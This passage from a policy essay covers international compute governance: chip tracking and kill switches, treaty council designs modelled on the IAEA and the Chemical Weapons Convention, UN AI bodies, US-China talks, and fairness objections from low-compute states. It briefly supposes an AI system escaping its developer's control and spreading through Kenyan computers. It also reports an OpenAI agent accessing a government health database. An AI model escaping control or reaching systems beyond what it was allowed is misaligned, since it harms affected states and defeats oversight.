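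Devices outside the chip come closer to the British and Norwegian approach. Baker and colleagues describe network taps that both sides would vet, and small computing clusters that both could guard, where inspectors would rerun declared work. An outside state might have an advantage as the host of such a cluster. Neither the United States nor China would want its developers' code rerun in the other country, and a third country with no frontier developer might be acceptable to both. The host would need only a modest amount of compute, but it would need excellent security and reliable electricity, so Switzerland or Norway could do this more easily than Kenya.

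### Inspections and remote control as a burden

Verification also places demands on states that are not under suspicion. An inspectorate that covered small clusters would visit university server rooms, and the host government would have to find officials to accompany the inspectors and keep the records. Inspections would cost a country with three small clusters far more per chip than they would cost the United States.

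American law may soon impose a form of verification without a treaty. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require American AI chips to carry a means of checking their location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the requirement would apply within a year to chips going to any foreign country, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would be one way to meet it. This would include chips sold in Kenya, which needs no American licence to buy them.

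*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. Congress passes that act every year but had not yet passed this one. The chip industry's association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's own staff had told him they could do it, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

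Some tracking has started without the law. In 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some chip shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). At the end of November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. A Kenyan neocloud would have to install it, and nothing in the announcement, as Faisal describes it, gives the Kenyan government the same information.

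Disabling chips from abroad would go much further. Four of the eight proposed agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include a kill switch, and three include offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence from some authority. Either mechanism could stop a forbidden training run quickly, but it would also let whoever controlled it shut down a ministry's chips during an unrelated trade dispute. Buying chips outright would then give a government no more security of supply than renting them.

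T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency, published a brief in 2024 that asks the G20 to prohibit remote hardware controls "without consensus". It argues that remote monitoring and shutdown would infringe other states' sovereignty, erode trust in compute governance, and give governments too much power over individuals' computing. It also argues that these controls would encourage each region to build a separate supply of chips, which most countries cannot afford. The brief makes an exception for narrow agreements on high-risk uses such as autonomous weapons, where it accepts that remote verification might increase trust.

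The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American group that backs the Chip Security Act, says the bill does not require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. It adds that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. These points address the fear of sudden shutdown and some of the fear of surveillance, but not the objection about consent, since the companies and the authorities are American and the buyer's government has no part in the arrangement.

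*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, also supports the brief's warning about separate supplies. It says that American checks built into chips could push governments in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe towards other suppliers. Few poor countries can switch while China has so few good chips to sell, so for now most would probably accept the checks. Baker and colleagues' proposal that several parties approve any enforcement action would answer more of the objection, if the host state were one of them.

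## Who gets a seat and a vote

A host state could approve or refuse the shutdown of chips on its territory only if it had a seat on the body that decides. No treaty has created such a body for compute, though researchers have outlined several. The drafters of older treaties on nuclear and chemical technology also had to give seats to states with very unequal capabilities.

### Two designs for a compute agreement

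Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, every party would enforce the limits on training, chip clusters and research, but very few would make decisions. A technical body would coordinate the inspections, and an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could admit others, and Scher and colleagues expect that these may include states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Kenya and Fiji don't fit that description. The Netherlands does because of ASML, and Taiwan fits it even better, but China is very unlikely to agree to seat Taiwan.

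Staying out would be worse than joining without a seat. The parties would not sell outsiders AI chips or the equipment to make them, and could add sanctions and visa bans. If an outsider came close to building superintelligence, the parties would disrupt the project.

The drafters argue that the council should reflect where power over AI already lies, and that an agreement is more flexible when few governments have to approve changes. Flexibility matters because the training ceiling might have to fall every year as methods improve, and a treaty that needed 190 ratifications for each change would always be out of date.

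But a council of two can act quickly only when both members agree. If Washington wanted to lower the ceiling and Beijing did not, the ceiling would stay the same, and no third state could break the tie. The council could also loosen the limits quickly. If the United States and China agreed to raise the ceiling for a joint project, the other parties would have no vote, even though they had given up large training runs and would share the risk of an accident.

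A council doesn't have to be small to act quickly. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Its parties, which include almost every state, can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratification, and the change binds all of them. If they can't reach consensus, they need a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. A compute treaty could instead require a majority of the states with large amounts of compute and a majority of those without. However, the parties to the protocol normally meet once a year, which might be too slow to respond to a sudden advance in training methods.

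In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a wider body, an International AI Agency that would promote AI research and access to AI as well as monitor safety rules. It would grow out of cooperation between allied governments. Their AI safety institutes would test frontier models, the AI summits would develop common safeguards, and the agency would later monitor compliance and try out data centre audits. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar states from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

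Certification would give a low-compute state a clear way to earn the right to import chips, through a law and an audit. But Kenya, for example, would have to regulate a kind of developer it doesn't have in order to buy chips for weather forecasting. An exemption for small orders would mostly solve this. The certification standard would be a harder problem, because the United States and its allies would have written much of it before most states joined. In a related plan for joint training by the same allies, Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase.

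The import condition could work because so few firms supply the chips. Belfield notes that each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that export nuclear technology, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. A few supplier governments could therefore enforce the agency's decisions, but they could also ignore those decisions. If the agency certified Malaysia but the United States still refused a licence, Malaysia would have no remedy unless the treaty obliged suppliers to sell.

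### How older treaties shared out the seats

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a General Conference, where every member has one vote, and a 35-member Board of Governors that makes most of the important decisions. Under Article VI of the agency's statute, the outgoing Board designates "the ten members most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It then adds the most advanced member from any of eight world regions that the ten don't include. In practice, this fills 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members to two-year terms, with a set number from each region.

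Elected members have the same vote as designated ones. Kenya, which has no nuclear power station, sat on the Board from 2022 to 2024. In February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Ghana and Yemen voted in favour and Cuba and Venezuela against, and none of the four had a power reactor.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a 41-member Executive Council whose members serve two-year terms. Article VIII gives every party the right to a turn, but sets aside some of each region's seats for states with large chemical industries. Africa, for instance, has nine seats, and three of them normally go to the states "with the most significant national chemical industry in the region", as shown by published international data. Across all regions, 16 of the 41 seats are allocated this way.

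Decisions of substance need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes. The 16 members in industry seats can block a decision if they vote together, but neither they nor the other 25 can pass one without votes from the other group. A large industry does not guarantee a seat. Russia, for example, failed to win re-election in 2023.

Any party to the convention, however small, can also demand a surprise inspection on another party's territory. The council can stop it only if 31 of the 41 members agree within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. No party used this power in the first 25 years. Even so, a similar right in a compute treaty would be very valuable to a state with no satellites or spies, if it could get some evidence to justify a request.

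Any UN member may join the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, but only the "consultative parties" make decisions, and they do so by consensus. The 12 original signatories hold this status permanently. Under Article IX, a state that joined later holds it only while it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there", for example by building a station. Seventeen of these states have qualified, and about half of the treaty's parties have no vote. Malaysia's prime minister criticised the treaty in the UN General Assembly in 1982 as an agreement among a select group of countries, and Malaysia joined without a vote in 2011. Research does not guarantee a vote, because any consultative party can block a new member of the group. In 2024 the consultative parties could not agree to give Canada that status.

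| Body | Seats | How capable states get in | How other states get in | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 | The outgoing Board designates them | Election, with regional quotas | Usually a simple majority |
| Chemical Weapons Convention council | 41 | 16 seats by size of chemical industry | Regional rotation | Two-thirds of all members |
| Antarctic consultative meeting | 29 | Original signature or research | Research, if nobody objects | Consensus |
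| Council drafted by Scher and colleagues | 2 at first | Founding members | Admission by the council | Both members, at first |

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers the best model for seats in a compute treaty. Chips can be counted, and Epoch AI already publishes estimates of who has them, so each region could reserve some seats for the states with the most compute and rotate the rest. Drafters would have to choose whether a chip counts for the state that hosts it or for its owner's home state. Counting by host would help Malaysia, but counting by owner would credit many of the same chips to the United States. The IAEA's test of the "most advanced" members would be more awkward, because governments would have to agree on whose models were better, and current board members would make the choice.

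The Antarctic rule would exclude nearly every state if the qualifying activity were frontier training. It would be more useful if verification qualified instead. A state could earn its vote by running a laboratory that tests monitoring equipment, or by hosting a guarded cluster where inspectors rerun declared work. Kenya might manage this with outside money, and Fiji might manage it only as part of a group of Pacific states.

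The United States and China might reject any council that could outvote them. The United States and Russia, which had the largest declared stocks of chemical weapons, accepted one vote each on a council of 41. But they had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of those stocks, so a hostile majority could not take away much that they still wanted. Frontier AI, by contrast, is among the most valuable things that American and Chinese companies make. A double majority like the Montreal Protocol's would protect the United States and China better, especially if only a few states were in the group with large amounts of compute.

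### Safety institutes and summits

Small groups of governments created several of the bodies that already deal with frontier AI. One is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies that test advanced models. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya's membership shows that a state without frontier developers can join.

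The network's members share methods and run joint tests, including one that covered ten languages, among them Swahili. The network has no power to make a developer hand over a model, so each institute depends on its own country's laws or the developer's consent for access. Political support for the original mission weakened. Chesterman points out that Britain and the United States had both renamed their institutes within two years of the first AI summit. The network changed its own name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

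At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The signatories included China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies voluntarily committed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In Paris in February 2025, the organisers replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

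India hosted the next summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, the first in the Global South. By March, 92 countries had signed its declaration, according to *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. The declaration covers seven themes, including wider access to AI resources, jobs and skills, and trustworthy systems. It takes note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to basic AI resources. Companies voluntarily committed to study how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages.

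The number of signatories tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, while the focus moved away from frontier risk. Neither summit set a limit on compute. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in the first half of 2027.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommends splitting the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would handle the governance of advanced AI, and countries would qualify for it by criteria such as national AI capability, legal authority over leading developers, expert talent and existing or planned regulation. Its members would choose the hosts, set their track's agenda and make up the steering committee for the whole series. Track 2 would discuss AI in the public interest, and the host or the steering committee would invite a broader set of countries to it.

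The criteria are looser than a compute test, so a state with good regulators and few chips might qualify. Even so, the proposal would give leading AI companies a place in Track 1, at least as observers, while most governments would have to wait for an invitation to Track 2. Chesterman's account of power helps explain this choice. States can still control markets, infrastructure and supplies, but a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. A summit needs information and commitments from those companies, so their absence would affect it more than Fiji's would, although Fijians would bear some of the risk.

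### The United Nations bodies

The UN General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies in August 2025, both limited to non-military AI. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The Assembly approved the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and two abstentions. The panel then elected Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as co-chairs.

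The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety, and warns that clear evidence of a danger may arrive too late for governments to act on it. The panel gives low-compute states a source of information that neither Washington nor Beijing controls, but no decision-making power, because its mandate is to inform policy, not prescribe it.

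Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before he joined an American think tank. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that the panel must take account of political realities to be useful to governments and stay free from political influence for its scientists to be credible. If it fails at either, he expects even its advisory authority to fade.

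The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all UN members, and its first co-chairs are Estonia and El Salvador. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups were due to meet for two days in Geneva from 6 July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026). Under the Dialogue's terms, the co-chairs produce a summary, not a negotiated agreement. The second session is due in New York. The South Centre wants later sessions held in developing countries, because travel costs and visas keep delegates away from Geneva and New York.

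China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. The World Internet Conference is based in China, and its report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which had foreign contributors, argues for a UN-centred system and criticises export controls for limiting cooperation. China has also proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. China gives up little by supporting a UN-centred system while American companies own most of the world's chips, and its position appeals to governments that resent American export licences.

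### Seven states in everything, 118 in nothing

Critics of AI governance often cite a UN count from September 2024. It comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of an advisory body to the Secretary-General, which checked which UN members had taken part in seven international initiatives outside the UN between 2019 and 2024:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states
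- the AI principles of the G20
- the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
- a statement by G7 ministers
- the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits

The seven members of the G7 had taken part in all seven initiatives, and 118 states had taken part in none. Chesterman, the advisory body's principal researcher, gives the second figure as "fully a hundred" and uses the count to show that the main documents on AI have hardly been global.

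The first number is less striking than it looks, because one of the seven initiatives was the G7's own statement, so no state outside the G7 could have taken part in all of them. The 118 is more informative, but it depends on the sample. The count left out UN instruments, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 states adopted, and regional ones, such as the African Union's AI strategy. It also gave the same weight to signing a summit declaration as to drafting a treaty. Fiji is among the 118, but Kenya is not, because it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

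The count of 118 is also out of date. It implies that only 75 states had taken part in any of the seven initiatives, so at least 17 or so of the 92 that signed in New Delhi must be newcomers. A new count would be well below 118. Even so, it would be weak evidence about who has a say over compute, because none of the seven initiatives contains a compute threshold or a rule on chips.

### Do open bodies ever set compute rules?

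So far, no body open to every state has set a binding compute rule, but not all such rules have been made by one powerful state or a few.

| Rule | Who decided | Other states with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| American chip export controls | US government | None |
| California's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold | State legislature and governor | None |
| South Korea's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold | South Korean government | None |
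| The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold | 27 governments and the European Parliament | Most of the 27 have little compute |
| Export limits on fast computers under the Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 governments | Includes Malta and South Africa |

The European Union is the best counterexample. France was the only one of its 27 members with a developer on Epoch AI's list of models above the EU's compute threshold. Governments such as Malta's and Latvia's still helped to make a compute rule that applied mainly to American companies, because EU members share a large market and a common enforcer, the European Commission. But the EU is closed to states outside Europe, and other regions would struggle to copy it. The African Union has 55 members, but its market is worth much less to AI developers. Okolo and Raji describe its 2024 AI strategy as non-binding guidance. The strategy sorts risks into environmental,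 system-level, structural and cultural ones, and does not sort models by compute.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an older case, in which members have agreed by consensus since 1996 on a list of weapons and civilian goods with military uses whose export each should control. The list includes computers above a set peak performance. South Africa, Argentina and Mexico have the same formal power to block a change as the United States. But a state can join only if all existing members consent, and each government still decides its own export licences. Russia is also a member, and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine has made consensus harder to reach. The United States and several allies have since adopted new chip controls outside the arrangement.

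States with little compute have also helped write binding AI law unrelated to compute. Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay were among the 11 non-member states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024.

There are two plausible reasons why open bodies avoid compute rules. States with most of the chips don't want a majority to bind them, as the American vote against even an advisory panel suggests. Many other governments also have different priorities. When UN members discussed the agenda for the Global Dialogue in January 2026, the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, raised missing infrastructure, poor connectivity and a shortage of skills. Even with full powers, a new UN assembly on AI might take up access to compute before training limits. The first reason probably matters more, because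 an assembly that wanted a training limit still could not impose one on the United States.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

A new international limit on training would most likely begin with the United States and China, which agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. The first dialogue took place in September, as part of the regular trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

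Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The administration uses "super intelligence" simply to mean AI, and China's State Council called the same arrangement the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. The two governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

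Before Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI and to create a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

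No public announcement from these talks includes a limit on training or chips. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The new American chip rule took effect the same day, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought it would test the improvement in relations. Washington made this rule, its only new compute rule of the month, on its own while it was talking to Beijing about other matters.

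States without a seat could still ask to be notified of AI incidents. As Washington and Beijing describe it, their incident channel is bilateral. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and spread through computers in Kenya, Kenyan officials would learn what the two governments knew only if one of them chose to share it. Nuclear law has a better rule. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges a state to notify "those States which are or may be physically affected" and the IAEA. The convention protects even states that have neither a reactor nor a place on the IAEA's Board.

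## The equity objections

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Many speakers from states with little compute thought the existing or proposed rules unfair, but for different reasons. Some objected that the rules treat states unequally, and others that the rules keep the leaders ahead, that the people at risk have no say, or that security is an excuse. A good reply to one of these objections often does not answer the others.

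### Unequal rules

India made the classic case against unequal rules in the 1960s, when it refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Applied to compute, the argument runs:

1. A compute agreement lets some states keep a technology that it forbids to others.
2. Rules about a technology should be the same for every state unless some difference between the states justifies an exception.
3. Having acquired the technology first does not justify an exception.
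4. Therefore the agreement is unfair.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that definition. Under Article II, every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament.

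These promises are not equally precise. Inspectors can look for a breach of Article II, but Article VI has no deadline or target. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, yet all five states still have nuclear weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

In 1965 the UN General Assembly asked for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. India took part in the talks and concluded that the text placed serious obligations only on non-nuclear states. V. C. Trivedi, its ambassador at the Geneva disarmament talks, said in 1967 that these states could tolerate a monopoly on weapons but not "atomic apartheid" in their peaceful development. He objected partly to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, which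 some engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. After India tested weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that if nuclear weapons made the five recognized nuclear powers safer, they could do the same for India. India also had a clear security motive, since China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later.

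India has not made this argument against a compute treaty, since none exists. But its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly in 2026 that India believes in "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

Defenders of a compute threshold would deny that it lets anyone keep what others may not have. A ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP names no countries and sets no qualifying date for an exemption, and it would apply equally to Google and an Indian start-up. Its form resembles that of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the same weapons for every member.

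A high training ceiling applies to every country but mainly burdens the few that could reach it. American and Chinese companies have to cancel real projects, whereas Kenya gives up nothing it could have done soon. The ceiling therefore differs from the law that the French novelist Anatole France mocked in 1894, which "in its majestic equality" forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. That law is unfair because it burdens only the poor.

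The reply is weaker for low ceilings, because these do have an implicit cutoff date. Dozens of models already exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The owners of these models could keep running them, while nobody else could train an equivalent. Many of the models are free to download, but the best ones generally are not. The draft also gives American and Chinese inspectors the power to approve other people's training runs, which is unequal wherever the ceiling is set.

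States just below the compute threshold have the strongest objection. India's public pool of chips could in principle complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in two weeks, so a low ceiling would stop India as it was becoming able to compete, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff did. Kenya and Fiji would also be treated unequally, but the ceiling would have little practical effect on them for now.

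A ban that applies equally to every state would avoid the problem of some states keeping a right that others lack. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council in September that governments start with narrow agreements all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would not limit how powerful models become, however, which is the purpose of training ceilings.

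### Frozen advantage

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, spoke at the same Security Council meeting. He took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing divides would worsen, as Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reported. His point amounts to this argument:

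1. A few states lead in AI, and the lead brings them wealth and power.
2. Limits adopted now would stop the others from catching up.
3. It is unjust to make a temporary lead permanent.
4. Therefore limits adopted now would be unjust.

Ha-Joon Chang's *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) makes a similar objection about trade, arguing that rich countries built their industries behind tariffs and then pressed poorer countries not to use them.

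Whether limits would stop others from catching up depends on what they restrict. Suppose the leader's largest training run is 10²⁷ FLOP and a follower's is 10²⁵, a hundredfold gap, and each can increase its runs fourfold a year. Suppose also that chip restrictions would cut the follower's growth to twofold a year. After three years the position would be:

| Rule | Leader's largest run | Follower's largest run | Gap |
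|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 × 10²⁸ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 100 times |
| Chip restrictions on the follower | 6.4 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 800 times |
| A cap of 10²⁷ for everyone | 10²⁷ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 times |
| Both | 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 12.5 times |

A cap that applies to everyone nearly closes the gap, because the leader has to wait while the follower catches up. Restricting supply alone makes the gap eight times wider. Even combining the two leaves the follower closer than it would be with no rule. But the growth rates assumed for the follower are optimistic. France or India might manage a fourfold increase each year, but a state with no large cluster would stay far behind in all four cases.

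Training compute is also only part of the leading companies' advantage. Under a cap, they would keep their finished models, engineers, customers and chips, and could use the chips they no longer needed for training to run existing models for paying users around the world. A cap might therefore narrow the gap between the best models without narrowing the gap in income from them.

The leaders would have to accept the cap, but Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his government opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). No rule in force in December 2026 caps the compute that an American or Chinese developer may use for training, while American rules, including the licence rule of November 2026, do restrict other countries' chips. Dar's warning is therefore a fair description of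 the second row of the table, which is roughly where the world is now. It is a much weaker objection to a treaty that also capped the leaders.

### Risk without representation

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly that AI will affect every state and should have rules that "every State has had the opportunity to shape". Dar said that decisions on managing the risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". Set out in steps:

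1. Frontier AI could seriously harm people in every state.
2. People exposed to a serious risk are entitled to a say in how much of it others may create.
3. A few governments and companies decide how much risk to create.
4. Therefore most of the world's people lack a say to which they are entitled.

Events have made the first step easier to accept. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent built by OpenAI had accessed a government health statistics database. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that no country could contain the risks of frontier AI by itself.

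The second step is the all-affected principle, restricted to serious harm, and most of the argument depends on it. A common reply is that states without significant compute also gain from safety they did not pay for. If the United States and China agreed to stop a dangerous training run, people in Fiji would be safer at no expense to Fiji. On this view, it is odd for Fiji to complain that it wasn't consulted about a free benefit.

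The benefit may be real, but it doesn't address Mottley's complaint, which is about control. It also sometimes comes with obligations. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require every member to register its clusters, admit inspectors and police its researchers.

A more serious difficulty is that a government that decides alone will tend to choose the level of risk that suits its own people. As a simple model, let each person accept a project as long as:

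probability of catastrophe < benefit to that person ÷ harm to that person

Suppose a project would bring $1,000 to each person in the state that builds it and $10 to each person elsewhere, and that a catastrophe would harm everyone equally. If everyone valued a dollar equally, the builders would accept a probability of catastrophe 100 times higher than the others would. Poorer people value a dollar more, so it may be fairer to compare the gains with incomes. If incomes were $80,000 in the building state and $2,000 elsewhere, the gains would be 1.25% and 0.5%, and the builders would accept 2.5 times the risk. On either measure in this invented example, the people who gain least would want the project stopped at a lower risk, but they have no vote on it.

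A right of consent is one possible middle ground between a vote and no say at all. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and other youth advocates, mostly from Asia and Africa, compares weak AI regulation to the trade in toxic waste. In the 1980s, companies in rich countries shipped hazardous waste to poorer countries with weaker laws. Under the Basel Convention of 1989, the exporting state must get the importing state's written consent before a shipment leaves.

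Requiring the consent of the receiving state works for waste because every shipment has a destination. A catastrophic AI accident could harm any state, so each large training run would need the consent of every state, and any one of them could stop it. The objection supports giving all states a share in setting the limit much more than it supports giving each of them a veto.

### Pretext

Dar also warned that a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion. A year earlier Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, had told the Security Council that AI must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025). The accusation is:

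1. Governments defend limits on other states' compute by appealing to security.
2. The limits mainly serve those governments' commercial or strategic aims.
3. Other states have no reason to accept a limit when its stated justification is not the real one.
4. Therefore other states have no reason to accept these limits.

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has long made the same accusation about other subjects. In 2023 its leaders opposed trade barriers that developed countries imposed "under the pretext of tackling climate change". Their New Delhi declaration of September 2026 says that unilateral tariff and non-tariff measures distort trade and conflict with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026). BRICS members also cite security for their own restrictions, as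 China did when it restricted rare earth exports in 2025.

The third step is too strong. Even if Washington adopted a limit to protect Amazon's sales, the limit might keep chips out of a weapons programme, and a state threatened by that programme would have a good reason to accept it. Most of the dispute is about the second step, which concerns the limits' main purpose. Officials usually have mixed motives and seldom admit to the commercial ones, so outsiders have to judge a limit's purpose by what it does.

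| What to look at | Suggests security | Suggests commerce | American rules by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt | Any buyer who accepts checks | The rule-maker's own companies | American-owned firms are exempt in the five listed countries if the exporter reports the sale |
| Whether money buys permission | No | Yes | In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers and said the government would take 25% |
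| Evidence about each listed country | Published and specific | Missing | Substantial for Malaysia and Singapore, thin for Brazil |
| Limits on the same risk at home | Yes | No | No cap on American developers |

The payment is the hardest of these to justify on security grounds, because a dangerous sale does not become safer when the seller hands over a quarter of the price. The exemption is more ambiguous, because American-owned firms are easier to prosecute. Commerce can't be the whole explanation for Malaysia, given the strong evidence of smuggling through the country, but it might be for Brazil.

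The lack of a cap at home means less than it seems to, because Washington does not claim to restrict chips in order to prevent an AI catastrophe. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax" during the UN meetings. Washington's stated aim is strategic, to keep chips from rivals and above all from China. The accusation has least force against the researchers' draft treaties, which are unlikely to be meant to protect American companies because they would ban those companies' most valuable projects.

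These governments' suspicion resembles a concern already covered by trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows restrictions for purposes such as protecting health, but not if they are "a disguised restriction on international trade". A separate exception for security is looser. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that a state must invoke that exception in good faith, and in 2022 another panel found that American steel tariffs did not qualify. The United States rejected the ruling, maintaining that only it could judge its own security. Drafters could write a similar test into a compute agreement, but they would face the same refusal unless the large powers agreed in advance to let someone else apply it.

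### What theories of justice would allow

Each of these objections assumes a view about when inequality between states is wrong, and philosophers disagree about that. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. If the same principle held between states, even a two-tier agreement could be just, provided that the poorest states did better under it than under any workable alternative. Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty often reason this way. A state without nuclear weapons, such as Fiji, is probably safer in a world with nine nuclear powers than in one with thirty.

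A training ceiling could pass this test if it reduced the risk of catastrophe and did not restrict ordinary uses of AI. The licence requirement for Brazilian firms would be less likely to pass, because it has no obvious benefit for poor Brazilians or Kenyans.

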